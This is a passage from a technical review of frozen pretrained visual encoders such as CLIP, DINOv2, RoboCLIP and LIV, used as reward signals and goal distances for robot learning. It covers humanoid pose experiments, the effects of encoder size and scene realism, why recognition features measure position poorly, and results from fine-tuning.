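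VIP's distance also helped simulated robots learn by trial and error. They reached a 40% success rate when the reward used this distance, but solved no tasks when they had VIP's latents as input and only a success signal as the reward.

### Poses described in a sentence

Cui and colleagues failed to specify kitchen tasks with sentences, but Rocamonde and colleagues had more success with body poses. They trained a simulated humanoid using only the CLIP similarity between its image and one sentence per pose as the reward, with no projection. A person then watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

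| Pose | Success |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

The rater was one of the researchers, which could have biased the ratings, but the splits are easy to tell apart from standing. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. The researchers suspect that the other two failures come from CLIP, since a robot with crossed arms looks much like one standing normally.

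The results depended heavily on how realistic the scene looked. With the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. In an older benchmark, where a car has to climb a hill, training failed until the hill and the car had realistic textures.

Model size mattered even more. Three smaller CLIP models all produced 0% success at kneeling, while the largest then available produced 100%. The EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and human labels fell steadily with model size, so the reward was improving even among the models that failed. This makes it hard to tell from a reward comparison alone when a model will be good enough. Projection also reduced the EPIC distance, especially for the smaller models, but with the largest model the robot already knelt successfully every time without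 it.

LEXA's cosine reward also did well on body poses, where only the robot itself has to match the goal.

### Comparing whole videos

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang et al., 2023) compares a video of the whole attempt with the goal. A frozen network trained on instructional videos turns 32 frames of that video into a single latent, $z^v$. The goal, which can be a sentence or one demonstration video, becomes $z^d$. The robot receives a reward only at the end of the attempt, equal to $z^d\cdot z^v$.

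Robots learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button from sentences such as "robot closing green drawer". Before any training on the true reward, the robots scored more than twice as high as two methods that imitated one demonstration, even though those methods had access to the true state. In a simulated kitchen, the network's latents didn't match the scene well enough for sentences to work, but one demonstration video was enough to learn each of three tasks.

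The robots copied the demonstrator's style along with the result. When the demonstrator twirled their wrist, one robot missed the intended contact point but still opened the cabinet by twirling against it near the hinge. A video score can reward how a task looks as well as whether it succeeds.

When Sontakke and colleagues replaced the video network with CLIP and scored only the last image, the reward gave no useful signal. They argue that a still image lacks information about motion. The humanoid result is consistent with this, because the humanoid got a reward at every step for a pose that a still image shows clearly, and it needed the largest CLIP model.

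Sontakke and colleagues also used the true reward to choose which version of each trained policy to keep. A user without that reward would have to watch the robot and decide when to stop training. On harder tasks, such as opening a tap, the robot sometimes approached the object without finishing the task. It then succeeded fully after training on one demonstration with recorded actions.

### Why good recognition can give a poor distance

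Recognition often benefits from ignoring an object's position, and DINOv2 is trained to match crops in which the same object appears in different places. But when a robot has to move a mug from left to right, success depends entirely on the mug's position. Cui and colleagues accordingly limit their method to tasks that visibly change an object, such as opening a door, and exclude tasks defined by location.

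An encoder that outputs a grid of patches keeps more information about position, but the distance formula may make poor use of it. Suppose a row of four patches shows a table, and a patch has the value 1 if it contains the mug and 0 otherwise. If the goal has the mug in the first patch, the squared distance to the goal is 2 whether the mug is now in the second patch or the fourth. Averaging the patches into one vector is worse, because the average is 0.25 wherever the mug is. Real patches also contain information about their surroundings, so the effect is weaker, but this is the same plateau that pixel distance has.

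DINOv2's patches are also coarse. Each is 14 pixels wide, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a 16-by-16 grid. If the camera shows 80 cm of table, each patch covers 5 cm, while a task may require the mug to be within 2 cm of its target. The patch features can still contain the mug's exact position, as Sakib and colleagues found, but that position has little influence on a distance summed over all 256 patches.

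Captions usually name the things in a picture and seldom give the angle of a door or the gap between two objects. CLIP can therefore reduce its loss without learning to separate states that differ only in such details.

Recognition features can still be excellent inputs for an agent that learns from a reward, because the agent can learn which parts of the latent are useful, whereas a fixed distance formula has to use all of it. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an encoder's accuracy at classifying photographs correlated at about 0.9 with how well agents handled unfamiliar scenes. Frozen CLIP did much worse than frozen DINOv2, which was also better at separating objects from their background. The gap in performance disappeared when both encoders could adapt to the task.

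### Which frozen encoder works best

Alrasheed and colleagues compared five frozen encoders in the same kind of planner: DINOv2, V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2 (which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels), and VideoPrism (which learns from videos with text). Using Euclidean instead of cosine distance didn't extend the short plannable range described earlier.

The encoders' ranking depended on the test. DINOv2 was best with five-step rollouts and random alternatives, but fourth when the alternatives were slightly altered versions of the expert's actions. Only V-JEPA 2.1 was in the top two in all three comparisons. The encoders differ in training data, output format and training method, so the study doesn't show which of these differences made V-JEPA 2.1 more consistent.

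The same encoder also helped choose among actions that were already sensible. Alrasheed and colleagues had a policy trained on images and instructions propose eight action sequences, and used a world model built on V-JEPA 2.1 to pick one. Success across 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. Such a policy proposes far fewer strange actions than a random search, so errors in the distance are less likely to lead to a bad choice.

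### Adding some task data after all

Ma and colleagues' LIV experiments show how much a frozen distance can gain from training on the task's environment. A planner pursued goals given as sentences, first with the encoders as released and then after fine-tuning on data from the same simulator.

| Encoder | Kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, as released | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with its own loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
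| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| R3M, as released | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| R3M, fine-tuned with its own loss | 16.1% | 43.9% |
| LIV, as released | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, fine-tuned with its own loss | 20.0% | 55.2% |

LIV's distances fell fairly steadily along videos of robots absent from its training data, yet it solved almost none of the kitchen tasks without fine-tuning. Smooth curves along successful videos were again a poor predictor of planning performance. The two fine-tuned versions of CLIP are especially useful to compare because they started from the same network. CLIP's own loss matched the last frame of each demonstration to its sentence but left the earlier frames unevenly ordered. LIV's loss, which also uses the earlier frames, worked much better.

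The encoder can also stay frozen while another part of the system adapts. Chahe and colleagues train only the predictor of a navigation model built on DINOv2. They take a recorded action sequence, add increasing amounts of noise to it, and measure how far each altered path strays from the real one. If path $i$ strays further than path $j$, the loss

$$\max(0,\;m_{ij}+c_j-c_i)$$

requires its cosine cost $c_i$ to be higher than $c_j$ by at least a margin $m_{ij}$, which grows with the difference between the paths. This reduced the average error in the robot's direction from 9.1 to 7.6 degrees. A contrastive loss that only separated the right actions from reordered ones raised the error to 13.8 degrees, probably because it pushed harmless variations away as hard as serious mistakes.

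*Rewarding DINO* (2026) keeps the image encoder frozen but replaces the fixed distance formula with a small network. The network takes the latents of two images and a text goal, and learns to output a score that ranks states in the same order as a true reward. This requires reward data, which the fixed distance was meant to avoid, but only the small network needs training.

### Asking a model to judge progress

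Another way to use pretraining is to ask a vision-language model how far the robot has got, or whether the cup is in front of the plate, instead of reducing the image to one distance. Such a model can in principle accept many different outcomes and ignore the stray mug, but the general models tested as success detectors still made many errors on unfamiliar robots.

More elaborate language processing doesn't guarantee a better reward. *Reward-Zero* (2026) compared CLIP's direct similarity scores with a method in which a vision-language model first captioned each frame. CLIP recognised forward progress more often than the captioning method, which recognised it in 12 of 18 cases with either of two prompts. CLIP was also faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per frame compared with about 2 seconds for captioning.

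At those speeds, scoring the 25,000 steps that RIG needed to learn pushing would take about two minutes with CLIP and 14 hours with captions. Speed matters even more in planning, because a search can compare thousands of candidates before each move. A latent world model also predicts latents instead of images, so a decoder would have to convert them before a vision-language model that expects images could score them.
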